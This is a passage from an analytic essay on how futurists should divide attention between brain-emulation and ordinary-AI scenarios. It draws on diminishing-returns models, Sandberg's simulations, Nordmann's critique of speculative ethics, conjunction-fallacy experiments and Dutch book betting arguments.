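| 97 to 3 | about 1,045 to 1 | about 32 to 1 | about 6 to 1 |
| 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 | 99 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |

The first entry is a problem for Hanson because it is a hundred to one, the same ratio he complained about. Someone who accepted his odds and assumed square-root returns would conclude that ems already get about the right amount of attention. At odds of 97 to 3, his complaint holds only if η is above about 0.75.

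The last row uses Metaculus' 1% forecast, and with it even logarithmic returns give almost exactly the ratio Hanson objected to. That 1% may be a little low for this purpose, because the Metaculus question, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, is void if neither kind of mind has arrived by 2060. The forecast therefore leaves out the slow futures in which ems have their best chance.

When the stakes are unequal, the best effort on scenario i is proportional to (P_i × W_i)^(1/η), where the weight W_i is the value of a given amount of work on that scenario relative to the same work elsewhere. The weight covers both how much depends on the scenario and how far study can help, so it plays the same role as q × G in the previous section. At odds of 97 to 3 against ems and with equal weights, ems should get about 0.1%, 3% or 15% of the attention, depending on which of the three curves is right.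 If work on ems is worth ten times as much, those shares rise to about 9%, 24% and 36%. At odds of ten to one against, the same weight would cancel the difference in probability, and the two scenarios should get equal attention whatever η is.

Gamblers face nearly the same problem. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) considers a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race and values her final wealth according to a power β of it. The paper proves that for any β below 1 (other than 0, the logarithmic case) she should bet in proportion to p^(1/(1−β)), multiplied by a factor that depends on the payoffs. This is the rule above with η = 1 − β. In the logarithmic case, she should bet in proportion to probability and ignore the payoffs. If β is 1 or more, returns don't diminish, and she should put everything on one horse. The logarithmic case differs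 for attention, because W multiplies the value of the work after the logarithm is taken and so still affects the best division. A horse's payoff multiplies the gambler's stake before the logarithm is taken, so it drops out.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The futures researcher Anders Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition and tested it with simulations in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* He assumed square-root returns and divided effort among scenarios in proportion to P^α, where P is a scenario's probability. An α of 0 splits effort evenly, and an α of 1 splits it in proportion to probability. He then drew the probabilities at random many times and checked which α did best on average.

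With two scenarios and known probabilities, an even split scored 1/√2, or about 0.71, where 1 is the value of having put all the effort into the scenario that happens. Putting more effort into the likelier scenario raised this to about 0.8. The exact averages are 0.80 for a split proportional to the probabilities, 0.81 for a split proportional to their squares, and 0.75 for putting all the effort into the likelier scenario. The exponent of 2 from the derivation is therefore the best, but only slightly better than a proportional split.

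With a hundred scenarios, Sandberg got a similar pattern at a lower level. Splitting attention evenly did worse than the alternatives on average, but it did better in a sizable fraction of runs because somebody had always done a little work on whatever happened. He admitted that this didn't fit his intuitions or Hanson's at all.

How effort is split between scenarios can make very little difference. If the odds are 97 to 3 in favor of ordinary AI over ems, and value grows with the square root of effort, ignoring ems completely loses about 0.05% of the achievable value. Giving ems a proportional 3% of the effort loses about 1%, because it takes too much effort away from ordinary AI.

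Sandberg objected to his own model because nobody knows the real probabilities of AI, ems or an alien invasion. He therefore tried the opposite extreme, in which the estimates were random and unrelated to the true probabilities. Dividing attention evenly then worked best. When people follow random estimates, the amount of work done on the scenario that actually happens is also random, and with diminishing returns, extra hours add less than missing hours take away. The loss from following the estimates was fairly mild, though, because people who concentrated on a few scenarios occasionally picked the right one.

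For cases in between, he mixed a share β of the true probabilities with a share 1 − β of noise. (This β is unrelated to the gambler's.) He found that the best α was about 2 for an even mixture, and roughly 4β in general. That rule can't hold up to β = 1, where people know the probabilities, because the derivation then gives an exponent of exactly 2, whereas 4β gives 4.

The half-and-half case also gives 2 because Sandberg drew the true probabilities and the noise in the same way. Someone who sees only the average of a true probability and its noise can't tell which of the two pulled it up or down, so her best guess at the true probability is the average itself. She should therefore square the average just as she would square a known probability.

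Uncertainty about a probability is no extra reason to spread effort evenly if the number already allows for it. If the things a forecaster rates at 3% happen about 3% of the time, she can put her 3% for ems straight into the rule, however little she knows about neurons. A forecaster whose estimates tend to be too extreme should first move them toward the middle. Under square-root returns, correcting 3% to 10% would lower the best attention ratio from about 1,045 to 1 to 81 to 1.

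People could also spend some of their effort on learning the probabilities before dividing up the rest. Sandberg found this surprisingly inefficient. In the two-scenario case, going from total ignorance to perfect knowledge raises the average score only from 0.71 to 0.81. Spending a share γ of the budget on that knowledge multiplies the final score by √(1 − γ), so even perfect knowledge isn't worth more than about 24% of the budget. In his simulations with a hundred scenarios, a modest outlay was worthwhile if the probabilities were easy to learn. If they were hard to learn, it was better to skip this step and spread the effort evenly. (His formula for this step sets the best exponent at about 1.4β instead of the 4β he had just found, so its exact numbers don't deserve much trust.)

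Sandberg nevertheless concluded that Hanson was right and that people should stop clustering so hard on favorite scenarios, because there are very many scenarios and the returns to forecasting diminish strongly. But with square-root returns and good estimates, the best allocation in his own model concentrates attention on the likelier scenarios more than in proportion to their probabilities. His conclusion also requires that futurists' estimates be poor and that futurists treat them as better than they are, which may well be true.

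### How quickly the returns to research diminish

When one scenario is ten times as likely as another, the best ratio of attention ranges from 3 to 100 depending on η, so it would help to know η. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that η should be close to 1 for whole fields of research. He imagined a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulties range from, say, a week of work to a thousand years. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude, and harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, then solving all the ten-year problems takes ten times as much work as solving all the one-year problems and yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds a similar amount. Researchers don't need to know in advance which problems are easy, because Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same curve whether they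 picked the best problems first or worked on everything at once. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt noticed the same pattern in new US drug approvals, although he pointed out that the growing scarcity of easy discoveries may not fully explain it.

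The approximation breaks down at the start of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. It's uncertain how well a count of eminent people measures progress. (Rescher also used a rule called Rousseau's law, which Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, was trying to trace. By that rule, a population of n people has about √n highly visible members.)

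If the finding carries over, it counts against Hanson's argument, because the study of ems is a very young field. Suppose every subject has square-root returns while it is young and logarithmic returns once it matures. If ordinary AI is mature and ems are not, then at odds of ten to one the best attention ratio is between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. It moves toward 10 to 1 as the study of ems matures.

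Data on individual researchers give even lower values of η. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared the grants of 374 Canadian scientists with the impact of their papers. They fitted curves in which impact grows as funding to the power b, which corresponds to an η of 1 − b. Across three disciplines and four measures of impact, b ranged from 0.22 to 1.14 and was below 1 in eleven of the twelve cases. A typical value was a little under 0.6, which, taken literally, would turn odds of ten to one into an attention ratio of roughly 200 to 1.

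It shouldn't be taken literally, because a scientist's grant is very different from the total effort on a subject, and funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact. Any curve of this form with a positive b also has an η below 1, so the fits could not have supported Hanson's second claim. Fortin and Currie used their results to argue for many small grants over a few big ones. That is sound advice when nobody can tell which applicants will do best, but it doesn't follow that a scenario everyone considers unlikely should get more than its proportional share.

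The main evidence for an η above 1 is Hanson's own experience. In *Idea Talkers Clump* he reported sharply diminishing returns to effort while he was working on his book. He may have been running out of things that anyone could know about ems. If other scenarios run out in the same way, the value of studying each one has a ceiling, η is above 1, and he didn't need to withdraw his second claim. But he may have been running out only of his own ideas, when someone with different training would have found many more, and an author can't tell which is happening from his own experience alone.

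### Start-up costs and overlapping scenarios

The rule gives every scenario some effort, however small. At 97 to 3 with square-root returns, a community of a hundred people should devote about a tenth of one person to ems, which probably isn't enough to produce anything. Hanson accepted that a topic sometimes needs a minimum number of people to be productive, but he saw little evidence of such a threshold here and much evidence against one.

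Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure such thresholds using the scores British assessors gave university research groups in 2008. Average quality rose with group size up to a point, then rose more slowly or leveled off. They defined critical mass as half the size at which the slope changes. It came to 5.3 people in economics, 9.5 in philosophy and theology, and 2 or fewer in pure mathematics, where they found no change of slope.

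If ems are like economics, then a proportional 3% share would be too few people out of a hundred but plenty out of a thousand. However, the change of slope in economics could easily be due to chance, and members of a department mostly work on different topics. In making the case for concentrated funding, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* repeats the view that small groups often lack critical mass. But *Academic research groups* (2015), which builds on Kenna and Berche's theory, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence of a threshold below which research is poor. Hanson wrote a book about ems largely by himself, so the threshold for producing something useful can't be very high.

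The assumption that only one scenario's research pays off is more doubtful. One reason is that the answer can depend on how people divide up the scenarios. If someone splits the 97% for ordinary AI into ten kinds, each with a 9.7% chance, the best share for ems under square-root returns rises from 0.1% to almost 1%, although nothing about ems has changed. With an η of 2, it falls from 15% to about 5%. Only logarithmic returns give 3% either way.

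Splitting the scenario changes the answer because, in the model, work on one kind of ordinary AI is useless for the other nine. In reality, work on one kind also applies to the others. Even between ordinary AI and ems, much of the economics of copying is the same.

Suppose that an hour on either scenario is worth a fraction s of an hour on the other, and that returns are logarithmic. For 97 to 3, the best share for ems is then

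(0.03 − 0.97 × s) / (1 − s).

With an s of 2%, the share of attention that should go to ems drops from 3% to about 1.1%. Once s reaches 3/97, or about 3.1%, ems should get no attention of their own, because people studying ordinary AI already learn enough about them by accident. At odds of ten to one, this happens when s reaches 10%.

The best share of attention for ems depends on which way knowledge carries over. If studying ems helps with ordinary AI but not the reverse, that share becomes 0.03 / (1 − s), which is 6% when s is one half. The economics of copying seems to carry over about equally in both directions. Em psychology is of little use to someone studying ordinary AI, and nobody will discover it by studying ordinary AI, so Hanson's case for separate attention is strongest for the chapters most specific to ems.

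### Why thinkers cluster

Hanson attributed the clustering to social motives. He thought that individual thinkers mostly aren't aiming for better understanding. In his view, they follow the crowd because its other members validate their judgment, and they enjoy defending a large group against weaker outsiders. He complained that people kept defining the topics of conferences and special journal issues to exclude ems.

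Lopsided attention alone doesn't show this. With square-root returns and odds of ten to one, even a community that cared only about understanding would split its attention a hundred to one. Hanson's estimate of the ratio also seems to include AI companies, demos and media articles, and much of that activity goes into building or selling AI rather than studying its consequences. The ratio among people who study consequences could be quite different.

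Sean Manning, a historian of the ancient world, offers kinder explanations in *Why Does Research Clump?* He shares Hanson's frustration with crowded topics, but thinks people join them largely because conversation is fun and human reasoning is weak. In some areas of ancient history, serious work appears only every 20 years or so, and by then the author of the last important article has forgotten the details or changed his mind. Most people are bad at seeing the flaws in their own ideas, so a topic with many critics makes more reliable progress. If Manning is right, each person's work becomes more valuable as more people join a topic, up to a point. Someone working alone on ems loses this benefit, a real disadvantage that Hanson's post barely mentions.

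Moving to a new topic also takes time and effort. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that the difficulty of learning a new area influenced how physicists moved between research areas. Experts on particle colliders were less likely than most to move, possibly because huge investments in accelerators had secured their work for years. An AI researcher who wanted to study ems would have to learn some neuroscience and a lot of economics.

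Even scientists who want recognition may spread out across different problems. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modeled scientists who choose between their everyday research and a race to solve a famous problem. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol, in descending order of ability, want to decode some ancient symbols. Each must pay 4 to enter, and whoever finishes first wins 20. After allowing for the other work he would neglect, Bob can expect to gain 1 if he competes against Alice alone. Carol would lose about 0.8 on average by joining them, so she stays with her own research. Bergstrom and colleagues found that such selfish choices can spread people efficiently across problems, but are not guaranteed to.

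Speculation about the future has no defined endpoint and no reward for reaching one first, so this pressure to avoid crowds is probably weak. Writers gain readers by joining an existing discussion, which fits both Hanson's account and Manning's. Both could be right, and neither offers data that would distinguish validation from the benefits of criticism.

*Rationally warranted promise* (2025), a paper on which research projects deserve pursuit, argues that slow progress on a topic isn't always a reason to avoid it, because it can simply mean that too few people are working on it. This argument for neglected topics doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Hanson also advised thinkers who can choose their topics to look for neglected ones. Suppose returns are logarithmic and ordinary AI gets a hundred times as much attention as ems. If ordinary AI is ten times as likely, the next hour on ems is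 worth ten times as much as the next hour on ordinary AI. If it is 99 times as likely, the two hours are worth about the same, and a thinker might reasonably prefer ordinary AI because there are more people to talk to about it.

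## Does studying an assumption make people believe it?

The calculations so far have assumed that studying the emulation-first scenario doesn't change the probability people assign to it, but in practice it might. Someone who spends three years working out how ems would live could come to find ems more likely without learning anything new about brains or scanners, and so could someone who spends a weekend reading her work. The leading expert on the scenario would then be one of the people most likely to overrate it.

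The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a well-known version of this objection in *If and Then* (2007), nine years before Hanson's book came out. He criticized ethicists who debated what nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might one day do to human beings, such as making them immortal or connecting their minds to machines.

### How the "if" gets lost

Nordmann criticizes a kind of argument in which the speaker first suggests that somebody might develop a technology, then says that one of its consequences needs attention now. By the end, the speaker is treating a mere possibility as inevitable. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

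His clearest example is life extension. He grants that if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality is already complicit in murder, so a question about a hypothetical future becomes a demand to support the research today.

People can come to treat an assumption as fact by extrapolating from a trend. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, according to which paralyzed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, the workshop concluded, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from spelling out letters by concentration to transmitting thoughts. In 2023,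 *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al.) reported that an implant let a paralyzed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation. The implant decodes attempted speech, not thoughts, so Nordmann's distinction holds, but the extrapolation was much closer than he expected.

Another way is to shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it's important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating the two outcomes as equally probable just because neither is certain. That seems unfair, because an alternative can be important to consider even if its probability is only 10%. It's also an unlucky example for Nordmann, since Metaculus forecasters now expect general AI about two decades before 2050.

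Nordmann's other main complaint is that ethical concern is scarce and that speculating about incredible futures uses it up. While ethicists debated machines that read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods, which Nordmann thought needed their attention much more. He made similar points about new materials and tracking chips. In the formula p × q × G − c, this lost attention is part of c, and its size depends on what the author would otherwise have written about. Hanson, for example, probably wouldn't have written about brain surgery if he hadn't written about ems.

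Nordmann also argues that we can't intelligibly imagine ourselves as other than we are, so questions about radically enhanced humans have no clear meaning. This objection applies less to Hanson's scenario, because ems keep the psychology of the people they are copied from.

Nordmann does allow some uses of improbable scenarios. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers have learned from the demon without believing in it. Nordmann is happy for people to discuss immortality in the same way, to find out what they want, but he objects when they present the discussion as foresight. Hanson claims at least conditional foresight, so this exemption doesn't cover him. In his review of *The Age of Em*, Sandberg wrote that Hanson had done too little to make emulation plausible, and that the book therefore looked "a bit too much" like the ethics Nordmann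 had criticized.

### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought attention should go where it can protect or create the most value, and that an issue's likelihood or how current it is can't settle this alone. Some events are so bad that it is best to prepare for them even if they are very unlikely. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, would destroy the Earth.

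This is the expected-value argument again, and it's a good reply to the point about scarcity. Nordmann has no method for comparing a small problem that exists with a huge one that may never arise. Roache set aside his complaint that speculation makes scenarios look more probable than they are, since she didn't find it compelling on its own. But it's a serious objection to her argument, because anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities needs those probabilities to be right. If a study triples its readers' estimate of a scenario's probability, it also triples the apparent benefit of studying that scenario further.

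In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (not Robin Hanson) quotes Roache's collider passage as an example of a "mere possibility argument", which draws a practical conclusion just from the fact that an action could lead to some result. His main objection is that anyone can construct an unlimited number of these arguments, for opposite conclusions. For example, it's conceivable that the measles vaccine causes autism, and equally conceivable that it prevents it. People mostly hear the possibilities that somebody has a reason to promote. Scientific evidence can often rule them out, as it did with the collider, because particles with at least as much energy have always been hitting the Earth from space.

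Hansson doesn't reject every argument of this form. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, since he loses nothing by putting it down. Synthesizing new chemicals might also conceivably end the world, but banning it would stop the development of new drugs. This criticism applies less to Hanson's case for studying ems than to Roache's collider example, because Hanson assigns a probability to his scenario and asks only for a book.

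Hansson also gives examples of fears that outlasted the evidence for them. In July 1974, biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in February 1975 a conference decided that the dangers were manageable and lifted the moratorium. More than four decades later, according to Hansson, activists and a good part of the ethical literature still described genetic modification as a largely unknown and potentially disastrous technology. This looks like Nordmann's syndrome on the scale of a society, but opponents of genetic modification have other motives too, so it's hard to say how much the original worry contributed. Investigation can also end a fear. In 1969, people worried that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth. They stopped worrying after chemists investigated and found that it didn't exist.

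### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of Nordmann's claim. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability both that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland.

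The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both an invasion and a break in relations. Yet the group that read about the invasion gave higher probabilities, with a geometric mean of about 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the other group. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

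An error of that size would matter for ems. In the earlier example, studying a scenario with a 0.3% chance lost $150,000 on average. Overestimating that chance by a factor of a little over three would make the same study appear to gain $200,000.

John Carroll (1978) tested the effect of imagination more directly in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, imagining a good or bad season for a college football team shifted expectations of the team's success in the same way.

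Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, addressed Nordmann's concern even more directly. They gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain how some later event in his life, such as a suicide, might have come about. After explaining the event, people considered it more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. So saying at the start of a study that its premise is hypothetical may not stop readers from coming to think it more likely.

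How far do these results apply to a book like Hanson's? Later work found several limits:

- Levi and Pryor (1987), in *Use of the Availability Heuristic in Probability Estimates of Future Events*, asked people to predict a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Imagining reasons why a candidate would win changed the predictions, but imagining only the outcome did not. This conflicts with the simplest reading of Carroll's result.
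- Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease with familiar symptoms such as headaches made it seem more likely. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, the effort of imagining them made the disease seem less likely.
- Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, repeated Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, about whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The error rate was 58% among people working alone without a reward. It fell to about a third when they were paid for the right answer, and to about a tenth when they were paid and worked in groups of three.

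The conjunction fallacy is robust in its original form, but incentives and discussion shrink it a lot. Levi and Pryor's result is the most relevant to Hanson. Reasons why an outcome would happen moved people's predictions, and *The Age of Em* is mostly about outcomes, with little about why ems would come first. The kind of defense of the premise that Sandberg wanted might well inflate readers' estimates more than the book does, though it would also give them better grounds for an estimate.

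None of these experiments lasted longer than a short session, and none involved a whole book. The direct test would be to ask readers for their probability of emulation-first before and after they read Hanson. The little evidence from actual readers doesn't suggest that the book persuaded many of them. Metaculus forecasters gave emulation-first a 1% chance nine years after publication. Caplan read the book closely enough to write a ten-point critique, and he concluded that the age of em was "astronomically unlikely".

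### What added detail does to the odds

Detail can make a scenario more convincing, but it always makes the scenario less likely or leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose a scenario rests on ten independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

If those ten assumptions are added to a premise with a 3% chance of being true, the whole story has a probability of about 0.3%. With sixteen, it falls below 0.1%.

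The chance that all ten assumptions hold depends on whether they are independent. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 80%, and if they conflict it could be zero. Hanson tries to raise this chance by choosing details that fit one another. Multiplying still works for such details as long as each 80% is the probability of that assumption *given* that the earlier ones hold.

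Hanson's own odds for his exact scenario, well under one in a thousand, already allow for this. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he argues that a scenario only has to resemble what happens to guide action, and he then estimates how often his analysis will be useful. The ten assumptions show why this is reasonable. There is an 11% chance that all of them are right, but about an 88% chance that at least seven are. A forecast of ten things about the weather, the roads and the hotel would still help someone plan a trip if seven of them were right.

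It depends on which seven, though. If a conclusion needs four particular assumptions, its chance is 0.8^4, or 41%, however well the rest of the scenario turns out. Hanson's wage argument, for example, needs cheap hardware, willing workers, competing employers and a government that allows copying. If the government forbids copying, being right about the other three doesn't help much.

Conventional scenario planners have a different defense. They write several contrasting scenarios to map out the possibilities, and say that no single one should be taken as a forecast. Hanson wrote only one scenario, which Sandberg describes as a vivid prototype somewhere in the middle of the possible em worlds. That makes it easier to think about in depth, but the reader has no other scenario to compare it with.

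### Premises that go unnoticed

Everybody argues about the emulation-first premise, but a reader can absorb other assumptions without noticing them. Hanson sets aside the usual philosophical questions about ems, such as whether they are conscious, and describes their society instead. In his critique at Econlib, Caplan says that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind" and that the whole book assumes ems are just as human as we are.

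Caplan's evidence is the book's subject matter. Hanson promises readers a look at the lives of their descendants, and by descendants he means ems. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a shorter assessment, Caplan estimates that about 2% of the book covers biological humans, and says a really agnostic author would have given them roughly 50%.

The 50% is too high. Ems vastly outnumber humans in the scenario and do nearly all the work, so an economist with no opinion about consciousness would still write mostly about ems. Caplan's point about the wording is stronger. Calling ems "descendants", or saying that most of them are "poor", invites the reader to count them as people.

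Hanson replied to other readers in the comments under the critique but didn't address this charge. He came closest a week later, when Caplan asked him how he valued different futures and posted his answers at Econlib (2016). Hanson insisted that he was an expert "on facts, not on values", so his values shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of the book. He then gave a 2 out of 10 to a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to a future that reaches the em stage, and a 4.9 to the same future if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan said this explained the book's lack of interest in mankind.

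In the comments, Hanson objected that a drop from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount. He also called it bizarre to think that only creatures made of particular atoms can be conscious or have moral value. Hanson was defending the assumption, so Caplan was right that he holds it. The book's wage argument doesn't need the assumption, since an em that behaves exactly like a certain lawyer will take the same jobs whether or not it feels anything. But we can't judge whether a world of ems on subsistence wages is good or terrible without deciding whether ems have experiences.

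Caplan found another hidden premise in the choice of whom to copy. Hanson bases his predictions about ems on what humans typically do, but employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expects them to choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, most of the book's detail about em society is wrong.

Whether humans keep their property depends on whether ems are docile. Ems in the scenario live through millennia in a human year. Caplan calculates that if each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance over a human year is around 40%. (That corresponds to about a hundred generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.) He sees no serious threat if ems are docile. Both forecasts accept that ems come first, so a reader who concentrated on that premise would miss the one about docility.

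Caplan is most scornful about growth. Hanson estimated from past economic eras that an em economy would double every week to every month, and he admitted that this was "only a weak clue". He then used one month in the rest of the book. Caplan thinks zoning, regulation and scarce resources would prevent growth anywhere near that fast, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Whoever is right, the estimate is a small example of what Nordmann described. It starts as a weak clue and becomes a fixed number in later chapters, and a reader who starts there can't tell how weak it was.

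### Keeping the "if" visible

Several people who defend speculation ask authors to be open about it. In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) concludes that speculation can motivate valuable work, particularly when authors acknowledge their assumptions. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation only if authors make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering, and he doesn't count the result as applied ethics. Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip went further, as *From Nano to Quantum* recounts, and called for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical debate about it begins.

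For a scenario like Hanson's, the simplest practice is to print the probability of the premise next to each important conclusion. With the figures from the first section, the claim about wages would read, "50% if ems come first, 1.5% overall." The second number is for readers who open the book in the middle. The author should also write down the probability of the premise before starting work, and should justify any later increase with evidence about brains, computers or AI. If only her familiarity with the scenario has changed, the increase probably comes from imagining it.

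Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained one outcome became less biased toward it after explaining a plausible alternative. An author writing about ems could therefore also add a chapter on ordinary AI arriving first. She would have to check that her probabilities still add up to 100%, because Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through many scenarios could end up giving too much probability to all of them.

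Finally, the author can say what each conclusion needs besides the premise, and what is left of it if the premise fails. For four of Hanson's conclusions, that might look like this:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides ems coming first | If ordinary AI comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages fall to near the cost of running a worker | Cheap hardware and freedom to copy | Mostly survives |
| The economy doubles every month | Few physical or political bottlenecks | Faster growth may survive, but the figure of one month is doubtful either way |
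| Workers fall in love and practice religions | Employers who copy people with ordinary personalities | Fails |
| Most people are poor | Ems count as people | Depends on whether the AI systems count as people |

Sandberg suggests a good way to fill in the middle column, which is to look for the smallest change in assumptions that would radically change the outcome. For example, he asks what it would take to make lives precious in the em world, or to make change slow.

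## Probabilities as betting odds

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, that a person's credence shows in the odds at which she would bet. On this view, an author who gives ems a 3% chance of coming first is describing the odds at which she would bet on it. The number can't be a frequency, because there will be only one race. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view and developed it in *Foresight* (1937).

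The $100 ticket from the first section could instead pay $1 if ems come first. Someone with a credence of 3% should gladly buy that ticket at 2 cents or sell it at 4, and be willing to do either at 3. De Finetti turned this into a way of measuring credences. She names a price, and then an opponent decides whether she buys or sells at that price. Her only safe choice is 3 cents, the price that matches her credence. If she says 10 cents, he can make her pay 10 cents for something she values at 3, and if she says 1 cent, he can make her sell it for less than she thinks it is worth.

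### Prices that guarantee a loss

Suppose she prices that ticket at 5 cents and a second ticket, which pays $1 if ems *don't* come first, at 90 cents. An opponent buys both for 95 cents. Exactly one of the tickets will win, so she pays out $1 and loses 5 cents whatever happens. If she had priced the second ticket at 97 cents, the opponent would have sold her both for $1.02, and she would have lost 2 cents. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

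Gamblers call a set of bets a book, and philosophers call a set that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The opponent can make one once he notices that her prices are inconsistent, even if he knows nothing about brains or AI.

The conjunction fallacy from the previous section has the same defect. Someone who held both groups' estimates would sell a $1 ticket on a break in US–Soviet relations for 0.14 cents and buy one on the same break plus an invasion of Poland for 0.47 cents. She loses 0.33 cents at the start and can never get it back, because whenever she collects $1 on the ticket she bought, she must pay out $1 on the one she sold.

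De Finetti proved the general result that some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the prices break the rules of probability. He called prices that allow no such set of bets coherent.

### Bets that lapse if the premise fails

Hanson's claim about wages is conditional on ems coming first, so it needs a different ticket. This one pays $1 if ems come first and wages collapse, and nothing if ems come first and wages hold up. If ems don't come first, the bet is called off and the buyer gets her money back. The ticket's fair price in dollars is the conditional probability that wages collapse, given that ems come first.

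The first section multiplied a 3% premise by a 50% conditional probability to get 1.5%. Betting gives a reason for multiplying. Suppose someone prices "ems first" at 3 cents and the called-off ticket at 50 cents, but prices an ordinary ticket on "ems first and wages collapse" at 1 cent instead of 1.5. An opponent buys the ordinary ticket from her. He then sells her the called-off ticket, along with half a ticket on "ems first". Her gains and losses in cents are:

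| What she does | Ems first, wages collapse | Ems first, wages hold up | Ems not first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells the ordinary ticket for 1 | −99 | +1 | +1 |
| Buys the called-off ticket for 50 | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Buys half a ticket on "ems first" for 1.5 | +48.5 | +48.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

She loses half a cent in every case, which is exactly how far her price was from 1.5.

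With a called-off bet, Caplan could bet against the wage argument in *The Age of Em* without conceding anything about the premise. But if the premise has a 3% chance of coming true, the bet has a 97% chance of being called off, so a $1,000 stake justifies only as much thought as a $30 stake on a bet that is certain to be settled.

### Coherent and wrong

The Dutch book argument tests whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. Someone who gives a 95% chance to ems coming first and 5% to everything else is coherent, and so is someone who gives ems 0.1% and everything else 99.9%. Ramsey knew this, and distinguished a logic of consistency from a logic of truth.

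Even as an argument for consistency, it has critics, who point out that you can avoid losing money by refusing to bet. The usual reply is that the loss only illustrates a fault that was already there. The two tickets together guarantee a dollar, so someone who prices them at 5 and 90 cents values that dollar at 95 cents when it is split into two tickets.

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected that this reply assumes the price of a package must equal the sum of the prices of its parts. That's reasonable for pennies but less so for large stakes. Somebody might happily risk half her savings on either of two bets and still refuse to make both.

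Alan Hájek, another philosopher, pointed out that incoherence can also guarantee a profit. If an opponent *sells* both tickets at 5 and 90 cents, the buyer is certain to gain 5 cents. Hájek repaired the argument by noting that a coherent person would accept that bargain too, since she values the pair at a dollar, without ever being open to the sure loss.

The argument also requires a person to buy and sell tickets at the same price. Most people would ask more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy it, particularly when the bet is on something as obscure as ems. Somebody also has to settle the tickets. If nobody ever builds any kind of human-level AI, then "ems not first" is true, but the holder of that ticket can never collect.

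### What the emulation wagers imply

If a bettor gains W when she is right and loses L when she is wrong, she breaks even when p × W = (1 − p) × L, so the break-even probability is

p = L / (L + W).

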